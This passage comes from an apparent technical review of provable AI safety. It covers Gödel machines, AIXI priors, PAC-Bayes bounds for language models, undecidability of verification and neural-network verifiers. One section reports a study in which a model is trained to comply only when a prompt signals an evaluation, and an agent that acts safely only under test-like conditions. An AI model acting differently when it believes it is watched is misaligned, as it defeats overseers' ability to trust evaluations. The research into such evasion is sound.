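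Adding the principle to T produces a system that can prove anything, including that the successor's default is the worst policy available. Fallenstein and Soares also give an informal version of this problem, which they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone to press a button eventually and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later, so waiting is fine. Every future self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

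There are partial solutions. One is a ladder of systems in which each can prove that the one below is trustworthy. An agent that starts on the seventh rung can rewrite itself seven times and then has to stop. A better construction uses an infinite sequence of systems, each of which trusts the next for a limited class of statements, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". This allows unlimited rewrites in their simplified model, but Fallenstein and Soares could not carry it over to Gödel machines. A Gödel machine's default is to remain a Gödel machine, and it can't rule out that its own proof system is inconsistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so by luck it might approve the best possible policy. The machine then can't show that a proposed rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is. (The lever example escapes this, because any delay loses reward no matter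 what the machine does afterwards.)

This is all consistent with Schmidhuber's theorem that a switch is optimal if the machine finds the required proof. But the obstacle is a reason to expect that the machine often won't find one.

MIRI also gave a more general reason to study agents that reason this way. An agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so agents have to trust smarter successors on more abstract grounds. Fallenstein and Soares, in the abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), call proof-based agents the best formal model of this abstract reasoning then available, though they say real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs.

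That has been right so far. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a survey of agents that edit their own code, says that practical systems replace "intractable proof obligations with empirical evaluation". Schmidhuber co-authored a paper on one such system, *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, with Wang, Piękos and colleagues. It studies coding agents that modify themselves and compete on software benchmarks, and finds that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve.

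*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to keep some of the rigour. It accepts an update only if a statistical test shows an improvement, and it divides a total error budget among the tests. With a budget of 5%, for example, it could allow a 2.5% chance of error on the first update, 1.25% on the second, and so on. If the tests are valid, the chance of ever accepting a useless update stays below 5%.

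However, the improvement is only in what the tests measure. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs a chain of updates that each raise a score computable in limited time but lower the true score. A statistical certificate for the computable score would be correct at every step.

### AIXI and the choice of prior

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealised agent that does not have to prove anything about itself. In each cycle it chooses an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each environment ν starts with the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it, so simple environments start with much more weight than complicated ones. AIXI updates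 these weights as observations come in and always chooses the action with the highest expected future reward.

The same weights define a measure of intelligence, the Legg-Hutter score. For a policy π, meaning a complete rule for choosing actions, it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the discounted reward that π can expect in environment ν, and the sum runs over all the environments. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. Nobody can run AIXI or calculate the score exactly, though, since neither is computable. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on AI beyond the human level, calls this the "big crux".

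Using AIXI as an ideal against which to measure real systems requires choosing a programming language, because the length of the shortest program depends on the language. For pure prediction the choice hardly matters, because changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that no such result holds for AIXI.

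Their main construction is the "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy, such as never switching the heater on, the language can be chosen so that one particular environment gets nearly all of the total weight. This environment looks normal as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives it zero reward forever once it deviates. An AIXI with this prior leaves the heater off as long as it expects even a small reward for doing so. It never corrects its mistake, because it can only discover that switching the heater on doesn't end its rewards by trying it.

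It follows that some versions of AIXI score almost as low as possible on a Legg-Hutter test that uses a different language. Conversely, for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a language in which it scores almost as high as possible. Leike and Hutter also show that a weaker kind of optimality does not distinguish AIXI from other policies. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every policy, including AIXI, has this property, because for each one there is an environment that rewards it and penalises the others.

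Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a perverse language would be an unnatural choice, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require that the chosen language be easy to translate to and from a standard one, but someone would then have to choose the standard. Extra exploration would also help, since an agent that tries actions at random eventually discovers that the threat is empty. But the exploring agent that Leike and Hutter discuss has to take actions it knows are likely to be very damaging or dangerous, which is a bad property for an AI meant to be safe.

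Versions of AIXI that a computer could run also have problems. AIXItl limits computing time and program length, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prior that stops it from taking any action. The original AIXI is not part of the world it reasons about. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are, but it builds on the same universal prior.

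This is an almost fatal problem for a standard. Unless the standard fixes the language, a vendor can choose one in which its product is nearly optimal. But fixing the language is the most important decision, and the committee would have no theorem to guide it.

### Agent theory in proof assistants

Since 2025, researchers have written more of this theory in proof assistants such as Lean. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) formalises the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a foundation of decision theory. Under this theorem, an agent whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The paper presents the work as a foundation for AI alignment and refers to "provable upper bounds on catastrophic outcomes". This claims a lot for the theorem, which applies equally to an agent that consistently prefers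 catastrophes. The checked proof also doesn't show that any particular AI system meets the conditions.

Moser and colleagues also provide Lean proofs of their main theorems, in which an agent is only a numbered program. In earlier work on the Löbian obstacle, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a way to reason in HOL, a logic that several proof assistants use, about a copy of HOL. They intended it for verifying systems that modify themselves repeatedly.

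*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) comes closest to a running system. Amin built an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, whose own rules can change while it runs. Anyone, including a language model, may propose a change, but the interpreter accepts it only with a Lean proof that everything that worked before still works. One accepted change lets a number act as multiplication, so (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The interpreter rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result, because no such proof exists for it.

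A companion program, *climber*, accepts new axioms if they come with a proof of their soundness in a separate, more powerful logic. This avoids the Löbian obstacle because each extension is proved sound in that logic rather than in the system's own. The system can keep growing stronger, but by Gödel's theorem it can never become as strong as the more powerful logic, which people have to trust on other grounds. The design is sensible, but it guarantees only properties that someone can write down exactly, and no one can yet do that for "the new version is a better and safer assistant".

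### Guarantees for training methods

The other kind of theorem starts with a trained model and asks how it will do on new data. One bound of this kind says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ · √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2m]

Here h is the model, R̂(h) is its average loss on m independent training examples, and R(h) is its expected loss on a new example from the same source. The loss can be any measure of error, and Δ is the difference between its highest and lowest possible values. P(h) is the model's prior probability, which someone must assign before seeing the data. In words, a model does almost as well on new data as in training if there is a lot of training data and the model's prior probability was not too low.

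PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this to a model drawn at random from a distribution Q that training produces. For a loss between 0 and 1, a standard version is

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + log(2√m/δ)) / 2m]

where KL(Q‖P) measures how far training has moved Q from the prior P. If Q is a single model, KL(Q‖P) equals log 1/P(h), and the two bounds nearly coincide.

The usual prior gives more probability to models that compress well, much as AIXI's prior gives more to simple environments. For a model that compresses to C bits, log 1/P(h) is at most C log 2 + 2 log C. A bad prior is much less harmful here than in AIXI, because it makes the bound loose but never false.

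Suppose a thermostat network compresses to 100 bits and makes the wrong decision on 1% of 10,000 independent training readings. At 99% confidence, its error rate on new readings is at most 7.4%. If the network compresses only to a million bits, which is tiny by modern standards, the bound is about 590%. Learning theorists call a bound "vacuous" when it allows the model to be as bad as random guessing, and for a long time nearly all bounds for large neural networks were vacuous.

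In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first useful generalization bounds for language models, including models with over 800 million parameters. They trained only a small set of numbers, from which a fixed procedure generates all the weights, so the model compressed extremely well. They counted each whole document as one example because the words in a text depend on one another. They also had to mix a little random guessing into the model's predictions, because otherwise its loss could be infinite. So much compression made the models write ungrammatical text.

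*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) removed that drawback by counting tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of documents. This gave non-vacuous bounds for models up to LLaMA2-70B, which people use in practice. Roughly, the method works because the dataset is large relative to the compressed model. At 2 bits per parameter, the model takes up about 140 billion bits and the dataset has 1.2 trillion tokens, so the square root in the first formula is only about 0.2. However, the new bound covers only contexts that occur in the training data. It limits the model's average loss if the next token after each of those contexts were redrawn.

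Later work has extended these results in several directions:

- *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) gives a bound that improves as models get bigger, if the training data grows in proportion.
- *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) leaves the weights alone and bounds the performance of an optimised prompt.
- *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers training on tasks whose answers a program can check. It has to pay only for the change that this training makes to an existing model, which compresses better than the whole model.
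- *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), from November, covers models that grade other models' answers.

Some of the underlying mathematics is now machine-checked. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) describes an early example from 2019, when Bagnall and Stewart proved a bound in Rocq (formerly Coq) and used it to certify small networks. *AI4SLT* (2026) formalises more of the general theory in Lean. A standard could therefore require a generalisation bound with a machine-checked proof, and developers could probably comply.

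### Average error and rare harm

It would do little for safety, though, partly because the language-model bounds by both of Lotfi's teams measure how well a model predicts text. The internet contains plenty of fraud and abuse, and a model that predicts this material well gets a better bound. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues show that the quantity they bound is meaningful, because an estimate of it correlates at 97.9% with the accuracy of GPT-2 models on other tasks. But this is evidence about the models' capability, and a capable model can still be harmful.

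We could instead use a loss that is 1 if an answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The bound would then limit the average rate of harm on requests like those in training. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 requests would score very well on this measure, but at 100 million requests a day it would give 10,000 harmful answers. The average also doesn't distinguish a rude reply from help with a biological weapon. And the bound wouldn't cover attacks, because attackers don't draw their requests at random from the training distribution.

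Certifying very low error rates also requires enormous amounts of data. If a model made no errors in training, a tighter version of the bound limits its error rate to at most (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ)/m. For a rate below one in a million, the 100-bit thermostat would need about 83 million readings. A 140-billion-bit language model would need about 10¹⁷ examples, each with a correct label for whether the answer was harmful. Testers can avoid this dependence on model size by sampling the finished model on fresh data, but the result is still an average error rate.

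An experiment in Lu's *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) shows the difference between establishing low error and establishing no error. A program learns a rule by asking a teacher for answers and has to decide when it can do without the teacher. In one condition, 99% of the inputs came from a restricted set and only 1% from the full range. A statistical stopping rule with a target of at most 2% error let the program stop using the teacher in about 91% of trials. Its average error was then about 0.3%, and no trial exceeded the target. But a program can meet this target and still be wrong on some of the rare inputs. When Lu required certainty about every input, the same stream of examples was enough in only about 5% of trials, because the informative cases rarely appeared.

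The program always reached certainty about the rule within 16 answers when it had a list of the right questions. Lu could write this list because he knew the form of every rule the program might have to learn. Nobody has a comparable description of what a general-purpose assistant might have to learn, though a theory of intelligence would ideally supply one.

### Should the theory come first?

Some people think that developers should wait for such a theory. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) called for caution in building systems beyond the human level and set out theoretical problems to solve first. Ten years later, the campaign group ControlAI published "A Narrow Path", a plan for getting through the development of superintelligence safely. The Future of Life Institute's podcast about the plan, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* (2024), covers what a mature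 science of intelligence would look like and our inability to predict precisely what future systems will be able to do.

They have a point about the present state of the science. The field's most useful regularity is that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers add data and computing power. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, which tries to explain part of this pattern, says that the curve arises "for reasons not yet well understood". Engineers in other fields would be uneasy about relying on a poorly understood pattern to build something much larger.

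But "mature" needs a definition before a standard can use it, and the history of AIXI suggests that elegance and the number of theorems are poor criteria. Successful predictions would be a better one. For example, developers could be required to state, before training a model, which dangerous abilities it will have, and regulators could allow a larger model only after several such forecasts had come true. None of the theorems above would help much with these forecasts. The results on Gödel machines and AIXI describe agents that nobody has built, and no one has shown how close any deployed system comes to them. Generalisation bounds do apply to real language models, but only after training, when the model's loss and compressed size are known.

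## Theorems about what no verifier can decide

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that no tool, however good, will ever be able to verify advanced AI. They rely on much older theorems about three different limits. Undecidability means that no program answers a question correctly in every case. Intractability means that a program can answer it, but may need an impractical amount of time. Incompleteness means that a particular true statement has no proof in a particular formal system.

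### Questions that no program can always answer

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. Deciding this is called the halting problem. Suppose someone had a program, D, that could do it. We could then write a program G that reads a program's code, uses D to predict whether that program stops when it reads its own code, and then does the opposite of what D predicts. When G reads its own code, D's prediction is wrong.

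Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost any question about behaviour. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property. One example is the property of never heating a room above 22 °C. The theorem does not cover properties such as having fewer than 100 lines, which depend on the program's text.

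Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the usual proof. Let q be a program with the property, and suppose that a program that runs forever without producing anything lacks it. To find out whether a program M stops on an input w, we write a new program with two steps:

1. Run M on w and ignore the result.
2. If M stops, do whatever q would do.

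If M stops, the new program behaves exactly like q and has the property. If M doesn't stop, the new program never reaches step 2 and lacks the property. A verifier that could always recognise the property would therefore solve the halting problem. (If the silent program has the property, we choose a q that lacks it, and the same argument works.)

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program will never open the safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. A test of a million steps finds nothing wrong with the program.

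Rice's theorem is about all programs at once, so it doesn't make any single program impossible to verify. The thermostat's three-case proof, for example, is compatible with it. This leaves open whether the theorem applies to AI.

Undecidability doesn't apply to one pass of a fixed model over a limited context, because a verifier could in principle try every input. In practice there are too many. With 100,000 possible tokens and 1,000 positions, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point for inputs of L bits, which require 2ᴸ checks.

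A language model might never produce the token that ends its answer, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. But agent software can call the model repeatedly. If the software can also store unlimited notes, the whole system may be able to carry out any computation, in which case Rice's theorem applies.

Real computers have limited memory, which makes the question decidable again but doesn't help much. A machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, so it must stop or repeat a state within 2ᵐ steps. For a single kilobyte, that is about 10²⁴⁶⁶ steps. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is right about every program that uses m bits of memory needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some of them. It also needs at least about as much memory as the programs it checks.

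### Questions that may take too long

A verifier for neural networks faces a limit even without loops or unlimited memory. Many networks use ReLU nodes, which add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

ReLU(s) = max(0, s)

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue in *Reluplex* that verifying these networks is NP-complete, by encoding a logic problem called 3-SAT in a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and solving it means setting each variable to "true" or "false" so that every clause is true. A solution can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. A fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

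If 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false", a network can compute the clause above as

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

If at least one part of the clause is true, the network subtracts at least 1 inside the brackets, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause gets the value 1. If all three parts are false, then x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, so the ReLU outputs 1 and the clause gets the value 0. The ReLU ensures that a clause with two or three true parts still counts only once.

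The network computes this for each of n clauses and adds up the results. The property "the output is always below n" is then true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

One detail needs care. A network's inputs can be fractions, and setting every variable to one half would satisfy every clause. For each input x, Katz and colleagues add the expression

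ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

where ε is a small number, and require it to be at most ε. This doesn't work, because the expression is 0 when x is one half. If we instead require it to equal ε exactly, only 0 and 1 pass. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in this step and elsewhere in the proof and repaired them, so the theorem stands.

Their repair also shows that the difficulty lies in working out which ReLUs are active (those whose sum is not negative). Once we know that, the rest is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), a network with no nonlinear nodes reduces to a single linear program. But 300 ReLUs have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and one output.

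Unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is wrong, NP-completeness also means that some true properties have no certificate in any format that is both short and quick to check, however good the verifier is.

These results concern the worst case, such as a network that encodes a logic puzzle, and collision-avoidance networks aren't trained to do that. Katz and colleagues could still prove several properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, because their verifier could ignore many of the ReLUs.

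### True statements that have no proof

In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed that in any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, some true statements cannot be proved. As a result, some safe programs cannot be proved safe in the chosen system.

Pérez-Acle shows how to write one. He considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and decides which may run. The gatekeeper works from a finite "rulebook", and every verdict needs a certificate that a program can check. A program counts as safe if it never performs a specified forbidden operation, such as opening a safe.

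Suppose a program q searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook is sound, no such certificate exists, because q would find it and open the safe, making the certificate wrong. So q searches forever and is safe, but the gatekeeper can never certify it. Building q takes only a short addition to the verifier's code. Pérez-Acle built it for four simple verifiers, of 64 to 409 characters, by adding fewer than 950 characters to each.

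A gatekeeper can confirm every violation of such a ban by running the program until it breaks the rule, but it can't confirm every case of compliance. For two other rules, it can't always confirm violations or compliance. One forbids a program's published report from depending on a secret, and the other requires the program to eventually answer every request. Reports produced with different secrets may match so far but differ later, and a program that hasn't answered may just be slow.

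Pérez-Acle acknowledges that this definition of safety is narrow, since the forbidden operation is "a specified event, not a model of harm". But a verifier might enforce this kind of safety, and it resembles the limits that Tegmark and Omohundro want to put on AGI, so it is fair to apply the theorem to it. The gatekeeper loses very little by refusing q, since q does nothing useful.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use a similar program to prove a much bigger result, that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. In their definitions, a system is safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

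Suppose that system A judges whether programs always stop. The troublesome program asks A about itself, runs forever if A says that it always stops, and otherwise stops at once. If A never makes false claims, it can't say that the program stops, and so the program does stop. A human who assumes that A is safe can follow this argument and has therefore solved a problem that A can't. (The Löbian obstacle similarly arises because a system can't use its own soundness as a premise.)

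The proof is valid, but no human meets this definition of AGI either. If a program consults a mathematician, Alice, instead of A, and Alice never makes false claims, she can't say that the program stops, although colleagues who trust her can prove that it does. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not arguing for human superiority, and that their result doesn't rule out systems that are safe and general in looser but still useful senses.

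Their definition of "safety" is also far from the usual one, because a system that never makes a false claim could still give someone accurate instructions for making a nerve agent. They consider a looser version in which the system gives probabilities that may be wrong by up to 0.25. Even then, for any such system that always finishes, there is a program that stops with probability at least 0.99 but for which the system must answer "don't know". This is a real limit, but it again concerns a program written to contradict the system.

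Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, starts from the amount of information in an AI's behaviour. Let x be a record of one interaction, consisting of an input, the system's output and a written policy. P(x) means that the output satisfies the policy, and K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Hasan shows that, for any sound proof system and any large enough n, there is no proof of a statement of the form

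P(x) and K(x) > n

Otherwise a short program could search all possible proofs for one of such a statement and print its x. That program would need a fixed number of bits plus roughly log n bits to specify n. So x would have a description much shorter than n bits, and the proved statement would be false.

This is essentially a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The hard part is proving that x is complex, and the policy makes no difference to the argument. Hasan nevertheless concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity. This doesn't follow from the theorem, and it is false for simple policies. For example, if the policy is that a car must not drive faster than 50 km/h, the verifier only has to compare the chosen speed with 50, however complex the camera image is.

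Hasan defines safety as each output obeying a written policy, which is reasonably close to what engineers check. The paper recommends attaching a proof to each output. This is good advice, and it can work only because the theorem doesn't rule out such proofs.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita considers both fixed systems and systems that change their own code. For fixed systems, the paper applies Rice's theorem and Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem about finite structures. According to the paper, checking a safety property is decidable for any one finite machine, but no algorithm can check such properties across all finite machines. A program is "safe" here if the function it computes belongs to some chosen set. This definition is very general, but it leaves out what happens in the world after the program produces its output.

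Gumbau Mezquita also proves a result about self-modification. Let Φ be a rule that turns each program into its successor. A program "preserves" safety if it and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. For many rules Φ, no algorithm can decide which programs preserve safety. The proof again applies Rice's theorem, now to the property of preserving safety.

The paper then claims that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will have a safe successor. From this it concludes that only a narrow system, one whose behaviour has stopped changing, can have a lasting certificate. But the paper's own example contradicts the claim. In that example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and its successor gives an answer for the input 0 at most. No successor is safe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The only hard question in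 the example is whether the present program is safe, which the claim assumes is already known.

A weaker version is true. If a safe system may write any program as its successor, Rice's theorem applies to the successor. Moser and colleagues prove a related result, that no program can correctly certify, for every agent and every proposed change, whether the change is an improvement.

Developers can, however, keep the old version running until a checker accepts a proof about the new one, as Amin's interpreter does for changes to its rules. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) finds that safety and usefulness conflict over a long series of updates when a statistical classifier decides which updates to accept, but that a gate that verifies the updates can avoid this conflict.

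Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having one AI supervise another leads to an endless regress, because an adequate supervisor of a general AI must also be a general AI that rewrites itself. A proof checker is a counterexample, because it can be far simpler than the system that found the proof and never needs to change.

### Limits on tests

Some of the new results limit tests rather than proofs. In another theorem by Gumbau Mezquita, a verifier sees a system's outputs on a finite set of inputs in each round and approves the system if they are all correct. The theorem correctly shows that a system could pass every round by behaving well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. But Gumbau Mezquita is mistaken in claiming that every verifier that finishes in finite time must work this way. The thermostat proof covered infinitely many temperatures because it used the thermostat's rule,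 not a sample of its decisions.

Santos-Grueiro states the limit on tests more carefully in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (2026). An "alignment hypothesis" describes how a system would behave in every possible interaction, but a test can observe only a finite number of them. The system may also notice signs that someone is testing it. If two hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every interaction the test covers but different behaviour elsewhere, both assign the same probability to each test result, so the test can't distinguish them. Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability.

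The assumptions already contain most of the conclusion, but the situation is realistic. In one of the paper's examples, a simulated agent has to cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, but only half of the real ones do. An agent that takes the safe route when it sees guardrails, and a risky shortcut when it doesn't, passes every test. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply fully when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently otherwise.

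The paper also gives a bound that is useful in practice. Let I be the amount of information that a system's observations give it about whether it is in a test or in real use. Then the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most

√(2I)

If I is 0.005, for example, the difference is at most ten percentage points. Testers can therefore make their results more trustworthy by making tests resemble real use, although this is hard when real use varies widely.

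This definition comes closer than the others in these papers to what most people care about, because it covers what a system does when nobody is testing it. The theorem is a reason to want verification, because it applies only to evidence from behaviour, and a proof can use a system's code or weights. Santos-Grueiro says the theorem is not a universal impossibility result and suggests looking for evidence beyond inputs and outputs.

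### Refusing whatever has no proof

The standard reply to the undecidability results is that safety doesn't require a verifier that works for every possible system. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025, published version), Melo and colleagues accept that no verifier can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose building AI from components proved safe, using only operations that keep the result safe. This gives an unlimited supply of safe systems without requiring a verifier to judge arbitrary ones.

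One of their designs takes any model that always stops and adds a judge that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. For the thermostat, the judge could switch the heater on whenever the temperature was below 17 °C, regardless of the network's output. The resulting system is provably correct, and the judge adds almost no overhead.

It would have much greater drawbacks for a general-purpose assistant. As Melo and colleagues say, the main difficulty is defining the judge. A cautious judge would reject many useful answers, and a judge that looks at one output at a time could miss a harmful plan made of harmless steps. They also want the whole system to reach a final state after a limited number of steps, which makes it easier to check but rules out agents that work indefinitely.

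Pérez-Acle gives the most precise version of the reply. Let P be the set of all programs that follow the rules, and O the smaller set that a gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper only needs a set A that it can check, with

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

It may refuse anything outside A, including safe programs. The Linux kernel already works like this when it loads small extension programs called eBPF programs. Its verifier admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest. Proof-carrying code, another example, requires whoever supplies a program to supply a proof as well, so the gatekeeper only has to check the proof. Neither method conflicts with Rice's theorem, because neither has to give the right answer for every program.

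Sceptics can reasonably reply that a general AI is valuable because it can do almost anything, and that these methods work by restricting it. Gumbau Mezquita lists some of the resulting limitations. A monitor that uses a simple logic can't allow actions that the logic can't express. A system that must prove each action safe can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long. A system that must wait for a new certificate after every change to itself will be slower than a rival that doesn't wait. These are good reasons to expect verified systems to be less capable, but they don't show how much less.

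If every program may run for at most T steps, a gatekeeper can avoid refusals by running each program for T steps in a sandbox to see whether it breaks a ban. Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case, so a faster one must sometimes refuse or make mistakes. Another option is to let the program run and block the forbidden operation when it comes up. That avoids prediction, but it is suitable only if blocking the operation is safe, and an autopilot, for example, can't simply stop flying the aircraft.

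The share of programs a cautious verifier refuses depends on the programs and the rule. Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small language. For the rule banning an operation, methods that never gave a wrong verdict could settle 98.2% of the programs. For the rule about secrets, they settled only 42.6% of the programs whose true status was known.

Cruder methods accepted a smaller share of safe systems as the systems grew. In another experiment, the gatekeeper admitted only systems that didn't contain the forbidden operation. It accepted 71.9% of the safe systems with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. The acceptance rate of an equally simple check for the rule about secrets fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. An exact method could classify all of these small systems correctly, so safe systems were rejected because the checks were crude, not because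 of undecidability. No theorem gives the corresponding figures for trained neural networks, so researchers have to measure them.

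## How far verification of trained neural networks has got

The best measurements of what verifiers can settle about trained networks come from a yearly contest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool settled 94% of the problems in the main track, including every problem about a network with 138 million parameters. But most of the networks were far smaller, the contestants helped choose the problems, and most of the properties concerned small changes to a single input. The value of the result also depends on how the tools work.

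### Bounding the output of a small network

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both lie between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

where ReLU(s) again means max(0, s). We want to prove that y is never below −0.5.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works forwards through the network and computes the lowest and highest value that each part could have:

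1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does its ReLU.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1.
3. y therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

These bounds are sound, but −1 is below −0.5, so the answer is "unknown". Yet y can't get near −1. For y to equal −1, the first ReLU would have to be 0, which requires both inputs to be 0. The second would also have to be 1, which requires x₁ to be 1. The interval method misses this conflict because it treats the two ReLUs as unrelated.

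Linear relaxation keeps track of the shared inputs. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, following a rule that Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) set out in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. Suppose the ReLU's input s lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU just outputs s, and if u is at most 0, it outputs 0, so neither case needs an approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, then

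αs ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph.

The method then works backwards from the output. In our example, the input of the first ReLU is never negative, so that ReLU equals x₁ + x₂. The second has l = −1 and u = 1, so it is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Since the network subtracts it, we get

y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5

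The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0, where it equals −0.5. That proves the property, with nothing to spare.

CROWN is a well-known method of this type, and the tool that won the competition, α,β-CROWN, builds on it. The α is the slope of the lower line, which the tool adjusts to get the tightest possible bounds. A pass of this kind takes about as long as computing a gradient in training, according to Li and colleagues, so it is practical even for large networks.

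### Splitting the problem into cases

Now suppose we want to prove that y is at least −0.1. This is true, but the linear bound only proves that y is at least −0.5. Branch and bound deals with such cases by splitting the problem into smaller ones and bounding each separately. The verifier drops the parts it has proved and splits the others again, until it has proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time.

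One option is to split the input range. If we split the range of x₂ in half, the linear bound for the upper half (x₂ at least 0.5) rises to 1/3, so that half is verified. The bound for the lower half is −1/3, so it needs more splitting. If we split x₁ instead, the bounds are −1/3 and −1/6, and neither half is verified.

A good choice of split can therefore save a lot of work. A common rule is to split the input with the largest product of slope and width. Here that product is 0.5 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂, so the rule correctly picks x₂. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds lookahead, which tries out possible splits before committing to one. With this addition, two existing verifiers solved up to 57% more instances.

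The other option is to split on a ReLU. In the example, the second ReLU is active or inactive depending on the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, it outputs x₁ − x₂, so y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.
- If x₁ < x₂, it outputs 0, so y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at least 0.

These two cases prove that y is at least 0, the best possible bound. Cutting the inputs into smaller boxes never proves this bound, because the box that contains the corner where both inputs are 0 always has a linear bound slightly below 0.

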